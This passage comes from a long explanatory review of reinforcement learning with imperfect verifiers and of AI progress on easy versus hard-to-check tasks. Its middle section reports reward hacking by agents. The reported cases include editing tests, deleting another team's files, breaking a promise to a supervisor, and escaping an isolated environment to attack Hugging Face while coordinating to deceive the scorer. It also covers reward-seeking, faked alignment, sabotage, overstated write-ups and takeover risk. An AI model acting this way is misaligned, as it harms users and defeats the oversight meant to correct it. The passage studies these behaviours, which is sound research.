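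The automatic labels are the weak point. Kong and colleagues found that a verifier that misses an error once usually misses it again, so training on such labels could make its oversights permanent. The proof writer could then exploit such an error, and meta-verification wouldn't catch it because there would be no criticism to check.

### Turning ordinary text into questions

Another approach is to change the task so that it has an answer key. *Golden Goose* (2026) starts with internet text that contains good reasoning but no question that a program could grade. It hides a passage and asks the policy to pick the missing text from several options. The original passage is the answer key, so checking takes a single comparison.

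The process produced more than 700,000 tasks in mathematics, programming and science. Models that had stopped improving on standard training data started improving again when trained on these tasks, and they set new records for their sizes (1.5 and 4 billion parameters) across 15 benchmarks. A model trained on tasks made the same way from cybersecurity web pages beat a larger model built for that field.

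Converting a writing task to multiple choice rewards a policy for recognizing the right passage instead of writing it. A policy can eliminate three bad options without being able to write the fourth, much as the small network of Razin and colleagues could recognize round trips that it never produced. The conversion also treats one passage as the only right continuation, so any mistake its author made becomes part of the answer key.

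Guessing also adds noise. With four options, a group of eight blind guesses contains at least one correct answer 90% of the time. Groups in which every attempt fails therefore become rare, but many of the successes are lucky guesses.

He and colleagues describe an even simpler conversion that rewards a model for correctly predicting the next token of ordinary text after reasoning about it. Almost any document can supply such tasks. But the next token often depends on the author's taste, and then reasoning can't determine it.

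### Waiting for the answer

Many forecasts can be checked, but only after the outcome is known. According to *FutureWorld* (2026), *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on more than 110,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The events were already over, so training didn't have to wait for the outcomes.

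The reward was the negative Brier score:

$$R = -(p - o)^2$$

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% earns −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, that forecast earns −0.21 on average, compared with −0.25 for a forecast of 50% and −0.30 for complete certainty. Honest uncertainty therefore pays best in the long run. The training made the model's forecasts substantially more accurate.

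A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. All attempts at a question are scored against the same outcome, so if the event happens, a forecast of 99% scores higher than one of 70%, even when 70% was the better estimate. Only averaging over many questions corrects this. Scoring by outcome also gives no credit for sound reasoning that led to an unlucky forecast.

Using past events is also a problem because a model may have read about the outcomes during its earlier training. Turtel's model also worked from a fixed packet of information, so it never learned what to look up. *FutureWorld* instead uses a continuous supply of new questions about future events and lets the model search the web during training. However, each reward arrives only when the event happens. That delay is tolerable for next week's election result but not for a diet whose effects take twenty years to appear.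 Questions about what would have happened under a different policy never get an answer.

### Learning from expert examples

Experts have written many good answers to questions that nobody can grade automatically. Training a model to imitate these answers teaches it what they look like, but not the reasoning that led to them. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) uses the answers to train a critic alongside the policy, the model that answers the questions. The critic compares expert answers with the policy's and learns to tell them apart. The policy earns reward for answers that the critic can't distinguish from the experts'.

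The critic keeps learning, so a trick that fools it once may not work for long, a protection that a fixed judge lacks. On Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, the method did nearly as well as training with a perfect checker. It also beat other methods that don't use a verifier on mathematics and poetry writing.

However, the critic does not have to judge quality. If experts use shorter sentences than the policy, the critic may tell them apart by sentence length alone, and the policy will learn to write short sentences. The critic may also penalize an answer that is better than the expert's, because it differs from the expert's. The paper leaves several problems for later work, including stable training across different subjects, the number of examples the method needs, larger models, and a critic whose rewards people can interpret.

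### The outside information behind each reward

The methods need different things from the world outside the policy:

| Reward | Outside information | What the reward can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a reference answer | One answer per question | Correct answers in other words |
| Majority vote or confidence | None beyond the questions | Mistakes that most attempts share |
| Vote with a proof check | One formal check per question | Correct answers that the system can't translate or prove |
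| Vote with some true answers | Answers to a fifth of the questions | Shared mistakes on the other questions |
| Trained proof verifier | Human judgments of an initial set of proofs | Flaws that the verifier keeps overlooking |
| Multiple choice from web text | Text that people have already written | The ability to write the passage |
| Forecasting | What eventually happened | Good reasoning behind an unlucky forecast |
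| Critic trained on examples | Expert answers | Answers better than the experts' |

In Kim's terms, reference answers, event outcomes and expert examples are privileged information, while a majority vote and a Lean proof are auxiliary. The vote summarizes the answers the policy already tends to produce, so it helps while the most common answer is usually right and does harm once it isn't. The proof search does more than summarize the policy's answers, and its failures have different causes from the policy's mistakes.

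## Observations of reward hacking in frontier models

In the training experiments, researchers knew the flaw in the verifier because they had put it there. Outsiders know neither the training data nor most of the rewards for the leading commercial models, so they can observe that a finished model cheats but can seldom tell what in its training caused this. A model might edit the tests that check its work because it was trained on tasks with weak tests, because it was trained on example solutions that contained tampering, or because its training data included web pages that described the technique.

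Evaluators use the term "reward hacking" more loosely for models in use. These models receive no reward, so evaluators apply the term to any run in which an agent makes a task look finished by a method the user wouldn't accept.

### How often current agents cheat

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, scored as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. A run counted as cheating if the agent interfered with the scoring, met the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose, or did something off limits, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, the user asked the agent to free up space in a build cache, a store of compiled files shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that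 another team was still using and finished without filing a report, but it would have passed a check that measured only free space.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
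| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The low scores rest on very few instances of cheating. Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, and an average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios is what a model would get by cheating in one of five runs of a single scenario. A score of 4.1% is about what a model would get by always cheating in one scenario and never in the others. With so few instances, the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and the order of the models near the top is uncertain. The gap between them and the bottom two is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

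The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) classifies an action as cheating if it goes outside a task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. A language model reads the record of each run and flags violations. This monitor is itself a verifier and misses some cases, so the institute treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five frontier models in the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated, and that when asked about it afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

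*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the runs that passed. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but only 26.1% without cheating, so the raw score was about 15 points too high. Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1% figure with an audit by NIST, the US standards agency, which found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from a similar benchmark. Dreadnode's figure covers only successful runs, while NIST's covers all runs. NIST also cautions that its figures show what its current detection tool found and aren't absolute claims about any model.

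Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat. The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four cheated more with an instruction than without one, but some of those increases could be due to chance, since each model had only 23 runs per prompt.

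A model's cheating rate also depends on what it sees other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents still copied a cheat when it was labeled "rejected". These agents weren't being trained, so a rejected cheat remained an example for others to copy.

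The cheating carried over to new problems. When agents couldn't see teammates' work, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. Tests of one agent working alone may therefore not reliably predict how the same model behaves in a large team.

Some cheating has done damage outside the test. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark left their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 of the agents had exchanged messages about ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

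The evidence from everyday use is only anecdotal. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, of which a language model labeled 217 (6.0%) as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints or knows how many sessions went well, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often agents reward hack.

### Following the grader's wishes

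An agent can cheat out of habit, or because it has worked out what its verifier will accept. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates the two with examples. In a well-known racing-game experiment, a boat went in circles to collect points. It was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a reward. A model that could hardcode the expected test results, but doesn't because a grader would probably catch it, is reward-seeking without reward hacking.

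Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3. They had access to versions of the model saved during a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, they asked a late version for a random odd number and included a stray block of text describing a grader (their word for the verifier) that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

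An example like that could be a fluke, and a model may also recognize a planted grader as a test. So Højmark and colleagues used training, rather than the prompt, to change what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts describing a world in which the grader rewards one way of building a list in Python and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. Both ways of building the list work equally well, so if neither the grader's nor the users' preferences affected the model, the two copies should write much the same code. If the first copy uses the first style 70% of the time and the second copy uses it 40%, the model leans toward the grader by 30 percentage points.

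The documents had to describe a conflict between the grader's preference and another party's. In an earlier design, they described only one party's preference, and models tended to infer that the others shared it. A model that adopts the grader's preferred style because it thinks users like it too isn't seeking reward.

The researchers repeated this for three style choices at four points in the training run, with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law as the rival authorities. The model favored the grader more as training went on, while its preferences among the other three changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed on the other two.

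Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

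In each case the documents said that OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference. The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it had read any documents. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior, and with that belief it kept its promise more often than the early version did. More reinforcement learning had made the model's honesty depend more on whether it believed the grader rewards honesty or dishonesty. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report, showed the same pattern.

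A check on two open models supported the measurement. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained both on coding tasks until they learned to alter the tests. On one style choice, the average lean toward the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the exploit, so at least gpt-oss-120b had learned something broader than that exploit.

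Still, the trend comes from one run of one model, mostly on short coding tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and found no such effect. This is reasonable evidence against any claim that RLVR always produces reward-seeking. It is weaker evidence about o3, which probably went through far more reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues also warn that a null result can mean that the model did not absorb the documents.

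Højmark and colleagues summarize related findings that Anthropic has reported about its own models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training, and suppressing it lowered the reward. Awareness of a grader is weaker evidence of reward hacking than the o3 result, because a model can know that it's being graded and still do what the user wants.

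### Why varied training might make it more common

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework to explain why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. The toy model in *Physics of RL* gave a similar result.

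Suppose a developer has the budget for 10,000 attempts, split evenly across environments. A trick that works in only one environment has 1,000 chances to earn reward if there are ten environments, but only ten chances if there are 1,000. A habit of working out what the grader will reward can earn reward in all 10,000 attempts either way.

Doing the task honestly also earns reward in every environment if the verifiers are reliable. The prediction is therefore most worrying for training that mixes many environments whose verifiers are unreliable. It is also awkward for developers, who vary the environments so that skills transfer to new tasks.

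### Misbehavior that spreads from cheating

The training experiments with faulty verifiers mostly measured accuracy, so they would have missed changes in a model's wider behavior. MacDiarmid and colleagues looked for such changes in a November 2025 Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to fake agreement with its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, none of which the training had rewarded.

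Ordinary safety training on chat requests made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and "inoculation prompting" all helped. Inoculation prompting means stating in the training prompt that the shortcut is acceptable. The model still learns the shortcut, but taking it no longer defies instructions, so the model learns less defiance that could generalize. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy, citing later work in which it still led to undesirable behavior.

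Because the researchers supplied the information about cheating, the study can't show how often a production model would have discovered these exploits on its own. It still comes closer than most evidence to linking a faulty check in real training to its consequences. Anthropic published further research in August 2026, and according to Faisal, models that learned to cheat during training again went on to more serious misbehavior.

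### What developers disclose about their rewards

Chinese developers have published the most about rewards for tasks without an answer key. DeepSeek's R1 report gives the number of preference pairs used to train its helpfulness reward and the steps at which that reward was applied. According to DeepSeek's December 2025 report on V3.2, a language model judges answers to general tasks, using a separate rubric for each prompt. Reasoning and agent tasks have rule-based rewards.

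Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2 includes some of the criteria the model uses to compare pairs of its own answers. Training keeps updating this judge on tasks with checkable answers, in the hope that its judgment will also improve on tasks without them. Two of the criteria are meant to prevent reward hacking: an answer shouldn't open with praise for the user, and it shouldn't explain why it is a good answer. Moonshot concedes that its criteria may favor answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous. In 2026, it reported using several alternative rubrics for Kimi K2.5 so that the model couldn't tailor its answers to just one.

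These reports don't give the judges' false positive or false negative rates on the policy's own answers, which the theory of verifier errors would need. The full set of prompts and rubrics isn't public either, so outsiders can't trace a particular fault in the finished model to a particular reward.

OpenAI and Anthropic disclose less about the rewards used in training than about the resulting behavior. The o3 study, for example, describes how the model's behavior changed over the run, but not which tasks it trained on or how reliable the checks on those tasks were. Even OpenAI's research on training for good behavior omits these details, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026) had to build their own environments and data when they tried to reproduce it in *Beneficial Trait RL*.

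### Christiano's warning and the best reply to it

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, argued in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. In the lectures, which Field (2026) covered in *Sock puppets*, he also called the risk of an AI takeover within three years high. The o3 results support his argument about training, but they don't establish his forecast, which also depends on how capable models become and how much control people give them.

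The strongest reply is that developers can reduce reward hacking through training. OpenAI mixed a small amount of reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction into a model's ordinary training, using realistic scenarios that put those traits under pressure. The model improved on dozens of other evaluations, including tests of reward hacking and deception. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B but found much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve.

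Gray Swan's figures also fit this reply. The figure for Claude Opus fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between versions 5 and 5.5, though nobody outside Anthropic knows why. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that models are far from certain to come to care about scoring well for its own sake, especially if developers use methods such as inoculation prompting. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes such models as safer in many ways than ones that scheme toward hidden goals, but still a serious danger.

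A reward-seeking model would also do well on tests of reward hacking if it recognized them. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.5 faced a conflict between the coding style a user wanted and the one a grader favored. The model treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code in the user's style.

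## Comparisons of AI progress on easy and hard-to-check tasks

Wei's "verifier's law" predicts that AI will improve fastest on tasks that are easy to check. Models do perform better on such tasks in late 2026. Hardly anyone disputes this, but people disagree about whether performance on harder-to-check tasks will catch up.

### A chasm, a plateau or a lag

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They say that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify, and that AI has progressed rapidly on those. In their own first test, which used open-ended research, agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The philosopher Toby Ord predicted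 in June 2026 that performance on open-ended tasks will plateau at a lower level.

Todd (2026) argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on harder-to-check tasks. He argues that checkability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on these tasks but take longer, and that skills learned on easily checked tasks carry over. He expects four more years of current trends to produce AI that is superhuman at many hard-to-check tasks, though he says it may be improving more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing.

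The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2026 that being able to practice a task easily and repeatedly matters as much as being able to check the result. A task can have one without the other. A new restaurant's first-year profit is easy to check, but each attempt takes a year, and nobody can replay that year with a different menu. Karpathy draws a similar distinction by including resetting among his conditions for practice.

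The gap between what AI can do on easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks can grow even while the lag in time between them stays constant. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete with a given reliability. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), time horizons in the original measurements doubled every four months. At that pace, a two-year lag is six doublings, or a factor of 64. Suppose models can do 64-hour tasks that are easy to check and one-hour tasks that are hard to check, and both figures keep doubling at that pace. A year later they are 512 hours and 8 hours. The gap has grown from 63 hours to 504, but the lag is still two years.

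A widening gap in hours is consistent with Todd's claim, but a lengthening lag would refute it. Ord's prediction is harder to test early, because a curve that will level off later can look the same at first as one that won't.

### Putting a score on judgment

Todd's least checkable example is philosophical argument. Redwood Research collected more than a thousand conceptual arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety, and had experts score each one. The benchmark compares models' scores for the same arguments with the experts'. Todd extends the trend since 2023 and finds that models would match the experts in the first half of 2028.

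METR ran a similar test for its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. These results are compatible with Todd's trend, since models can be worse than people and still be improving. The latest designs could also have been better than earlier ones, even if none were useful.

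A model may learn to match experts' scores without learning to write a good argument, which is a broader skill. To measure progress on a hard-to-check task, researchers have to build a check for it, and they tend to base it on the part of the task that is easiest to check.

The same problem affects Todd's evidence on research taste, the ability to choose good problems and design informative experiments. In the benchmark he cites, a model designs experiments to improve a definite outcome, such as a fine-tuned model's performance on a task. A model with better taste reaches the same result with less computing. Scores began rising faster around the start of 2026. But the benchmark supplies the goal and a way to measure it, and a researcher choosing a new direction may have neither.

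Legal work is closer to an ordinary job. On the legal AI company Harvey's benchmark of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed only about 16% by November. Todd takes the two scores from separate leaderboards, one of them labeled version 1, so a change in the test may account for part of the rise.

Some of Todd's other cases measure adoption. Spending on AI for law roughly tripled in 2026. About a fifth of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated, and they bring in about a tenth of revenue, so they earn about 44% as much per title as other books. But sales also depend on price, marketing and how many titles a publisher can produce cheaply. In a *New York Times* quiz, readers preferred AI-generated text to text by famous authors more than half the time. That is better evidence about the writing, although liking a passage is different from judging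 a whole novel.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models can make a discovery comparable to a recent human one. That discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper on this technique and had to devise their own method to match its performance gains. They ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

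GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still gained less than the human method, and their results are harder to interpret because they had already been exposed to that method.

This failure doesn't fit neatly into a division between checkable and uncheckable tasks, because an agent can check a training method by training a model with it and measuring the model's performance. Todd argues that finding more efficient learning algorithms is probably a verifiable task, so AI could do it in as little as a year and then improve faster at everything else. Epoch's test is the most direct evidence on that argument so far, and it ended in failure even though the goal was measurable.

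Patel's emphasis on practice fits better. A unit test takes milliseconds, but testing a training method takes a training run, so an agent gets few attempts on a given budget. Novelty probably matters too. Owen and Bye note that AI can already do related work with a defined metric, including open-ended optimization. The test is also demanding because it compares the agents with a human success good enough to publish, not with a typical human attempt. It involves only one human discovery, so the 15% figure could be much higher or lower for another.

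Agents' performance also varies widely on work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well coding agents do in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). They failed this often even though code is supposed to be the standard example of an easily checked subject. The inference tasks may have been longer or harder, but "coding" is clearly too broad a category for predicting where agents will do well.

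### Benchmarks compared with ordinary work

Benchmarks made up mostly of easily checked tasks should overstate how well models do at ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tests this by comparing benchmark-based estimates of time horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published from their internal use. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based estimates for matching models are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

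Naam also estimates a time horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models on September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes. OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. Unlike a widening gap in hours, slower proportional growth counts against a constant lag.

Naam argues that benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark as success or failure, which excludes much of the messiness of real work. This is probably part of the explanation, but internal requests also differ from benchmark tasks in other ways. They may depend on knowledge that only colleagues have, and some may be impossible, whereas people had completed the tasks in METR's original measurements. The benchmark side of the comparison is also an extrapolation, because Naam converts general capability scores into hours. The comparison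 also depends heavily on the reliability threshold. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, which sounds far better than a 12-minute time horizon at 80% reliability.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This supports the view that benchmark scores overstate usefulness at work, but one round of testing can't show how fast the models are improving.

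### Progress that a pass/fail score hides

Successive models can improve at a task for years before one first succeeds. One researcher showed this by asking 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. In the experiment, a small network identifies a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. Two players take turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The models had to write code that trained the network and played the game. Each model made three attempts, and the researcher counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met.

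Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed by a pass/fail standard, while most attempts from GPT-5 onward succeeded. The number of requirements met, however, had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-4 implemented neither half of the experiment correctly. GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders for the difficult parts. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote code that looked mostly right but contained subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the lying player cooperate with the honest one.

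Some of this jump is arithmetic. If a model meets each of 14 requirements independently with probability *p*, it meets all of them with probability *p*¹⁴:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 49% |

Steady improvement on the parts of a task therefore looks like a sudden breakthrough on the whole task. This could explain the rise from 0% to 16% in legal work, and it could also explain a seemingly sudden jump in research ability in the future.

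The researcher also concludes that a task can seem hard to verify because the policy can't yet produce anything worth verifying. In 2023, the attempts were so far from correct that a check would have found little difference between them, and the task would have looked impossible to train on. GRPO has the same problem when every attempt fails. Once models could produce partial solutions, the same 14 requirements distinguished better attempts from worse ones.

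This result comes from 36 attempts at one task, which has a known solution that somebody could use to write the requirements. For a research proposal that nobody has carried out, a list of 14 requirements might omit whatever determines the proposal's value, as the medical rubrics omitted conciseness. Rising partial scores also don't guarantee eventual success.

### Looking for the features that matter

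If checkability drives AI performance, comparing tasks should show it. In June 2026, another researcher tried this with METR's time-horizon tasks. GPT-5.4 entered each task's environment and scored the task on about 25 features, mostly yes-or-no. These included whether an agent could check its exact score with little effort, whether it could undo mistakes, whether the task resembled common training tasks, and whether known methods were enough to solve it.

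Because longer tasks are harder for models, the researcher measured how far success on each task differed from what the task's length predicted, averaged over four models released before the summer of 2026. For example, if a model's time horizon implies 60% success on a task and the model succeeds 80% of the time, the task is easier for AI than its length suggests.

The researcher had named three combinations of features in advance as the most promising. All three had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was in the opposite of the expected direction. In the wider set, only the sufficiency of known methods was statistically significant, and only barely, on one of three metrics.

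The researcher doubts that this null result means much, mainly because METR's tasks are nearly all software tasks that a program can grade, so comparing them with each other can't show how they differ from tasks that no program can grade. GPT-5.4 may also have scored the features badly, since it saw only what an agent would see, without model solutions. Human completion times are uncertain too, and a model that cheats gets zero even on a task it could have solved honestly. The researcher still believes models are unusually strong at some kinds of task, and suspects that similarity to training data and the chance to improve a solution in small steps explain much of the pattern.

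### Whether skills carry over

Todd's forecast depends partly on transfer, meaning that training on easily checked tasks also improves performance on other tasks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 open models given extra training in reasoning. Most of the models that improved at mathematics did not improve as much in other areas.

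These models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues then ran a controlled test. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, using different methods. Reinforcement learning produced gains that carried over well to other subjects, while imitating written solutions often made the model worse at them. This is good evidence of transfer between subjects, but the other tests, such as science questions and coding, also had automatic scoring, so it is weak evidence of transfer to tasks without an answer key.

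More recent evidence comes from finished models. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game, which developers are unlikely to have trained them on. Models also rebuild large programs nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both tasks are far from typical training data in one respect, but a program can still check the answers. Epoch AI leaves open how far reinforcement learning carries over to tasks that are harder to check.

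Models may also come to depend less on training for each task. Epoch has models play a long, strategic board game repeatedly, keeping notes but not changing their weights. In August 2026, it reported that no model had learned much from playing. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* found that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first to improve substantially over ten games. Learning within a task might avoid the need for millions of training attempts. A player still needs to find out whether its moves worked, though, and a game provides that feedback quickly.

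### Which jobs reinforcement learning could reach

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, rate how suitable 17,951 tasks in 894 US occupations are for reinforcement learning. A language model first gives zero to any task that needs a physical body, which removes 43.9% of them. It rates the rest from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions. One is how reliably somebody can verify the result. The others include whether software can simulate the setting, how often feedback arrives, how much the task varies, and whether it leaves a product to inspect. The task's score is

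$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{average rating} - 1}{9} \times 100$$

and an occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by their importance. Data entry keyers come top with 76.1, followed by proofreaders and payroll clerks. Computer and mathematical occupations average 56.1 and construction 7.6, and dishwashers score zero.

An older, widely used index rates tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take. The two indices agree closely across all tasks, with a correlation of 0.91, but mostly because physical work scores low on both. Without physical tasks, the correlation falls to 0.38. Power plant operators and railroad conductors score high on the new index and low on the old one, since their work involves little text but has clear outcomes and fast feedback. The reverse is true of musicians and chief executives.

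Averaging the dimensions is questionable because it lets one make up for another. A task with the lowest possible rating for verification and perfect ratings on the other seven would score 87.5, higher than any occupation in the index. Yet if no verifier can tell good attempts from bad ones, J is zero and the policy has nothing to learn from, however well software simulates the setting. Mental health counselors score slightly above the median occupation even though the rubric uses psychotherapy outcomes as an example of contested judgment. (The many physical jobs also pull the median down.)

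The index measures exposure, a prediction about training, and was made without testing any AI system on the work. Someone must also pay to build a training environment, which is worthwhile only if enough people do the task at high enough wages. Laws can also prevent automation. Automating some tasks needn't reduce employment, because cheaper output can raise demand for the tasks that remain. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink make these points themselves and leave a comparison with actual adoption for later work. They repeated the ratings with two other language models and got nearly the same ranking, with correlations of about 0.97, but models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes about a job.

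### Why checkability is hard to isolate

In the occupation ratings, a single factor accounts for 69% of the variation across the eight dimensions. Tasks that are easy to verify also tend to be easy to simulate and to give frequent feedback. Some of this correlation may come from a model giving generally favorable ratings to tasks it considers easy. But if the pattern is real, comparing tasks can't show that faster progress is due to ease of checking alone.

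Differences in training data also complicate these comparisons. METR has speculated that agents do well at rebuilding programs because the tasks have a precise, checkable specification, because companies already train on similar tasks, or both. Scores on very different benchmarks also tend to rise together. Epoch AI suggests that this could reflect a general underlying ability, or just companies working on many subjects separately, for instance by buying training data for each. If the second explanation is right, a subject may lag because companies have spent less on it, even if its answers are no harder to check.

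Investment also confounds the comparison, because coding is lucrative as well as easy to check. But companies may also spend more on coding because easy checking makes the training effective. In that case, checkability speeds progress partly by attracting investment, and a comparison that held spending constant would understate the effect of checkability.

Progress is harder to measure where checking is unreliable. If a grader's errors are random, the share of attempts it accepts is the false positive rate plus J times the true success rate, where J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Suppose a model improves from 20% to 60% on two tasks, one with a perfect grader and one whose grader makes 25% errors in each direction. The measured score rises by the full 40 points on the first task. On the second, J is 0.5, so the score rises by only 20 points, from 35% to 55%. A model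 that has learned to exploit its graders can also raise its score without doing better work. The measured gap in progress between easy and hard-to-check tasks could therefore be wider or narrower than the real one.
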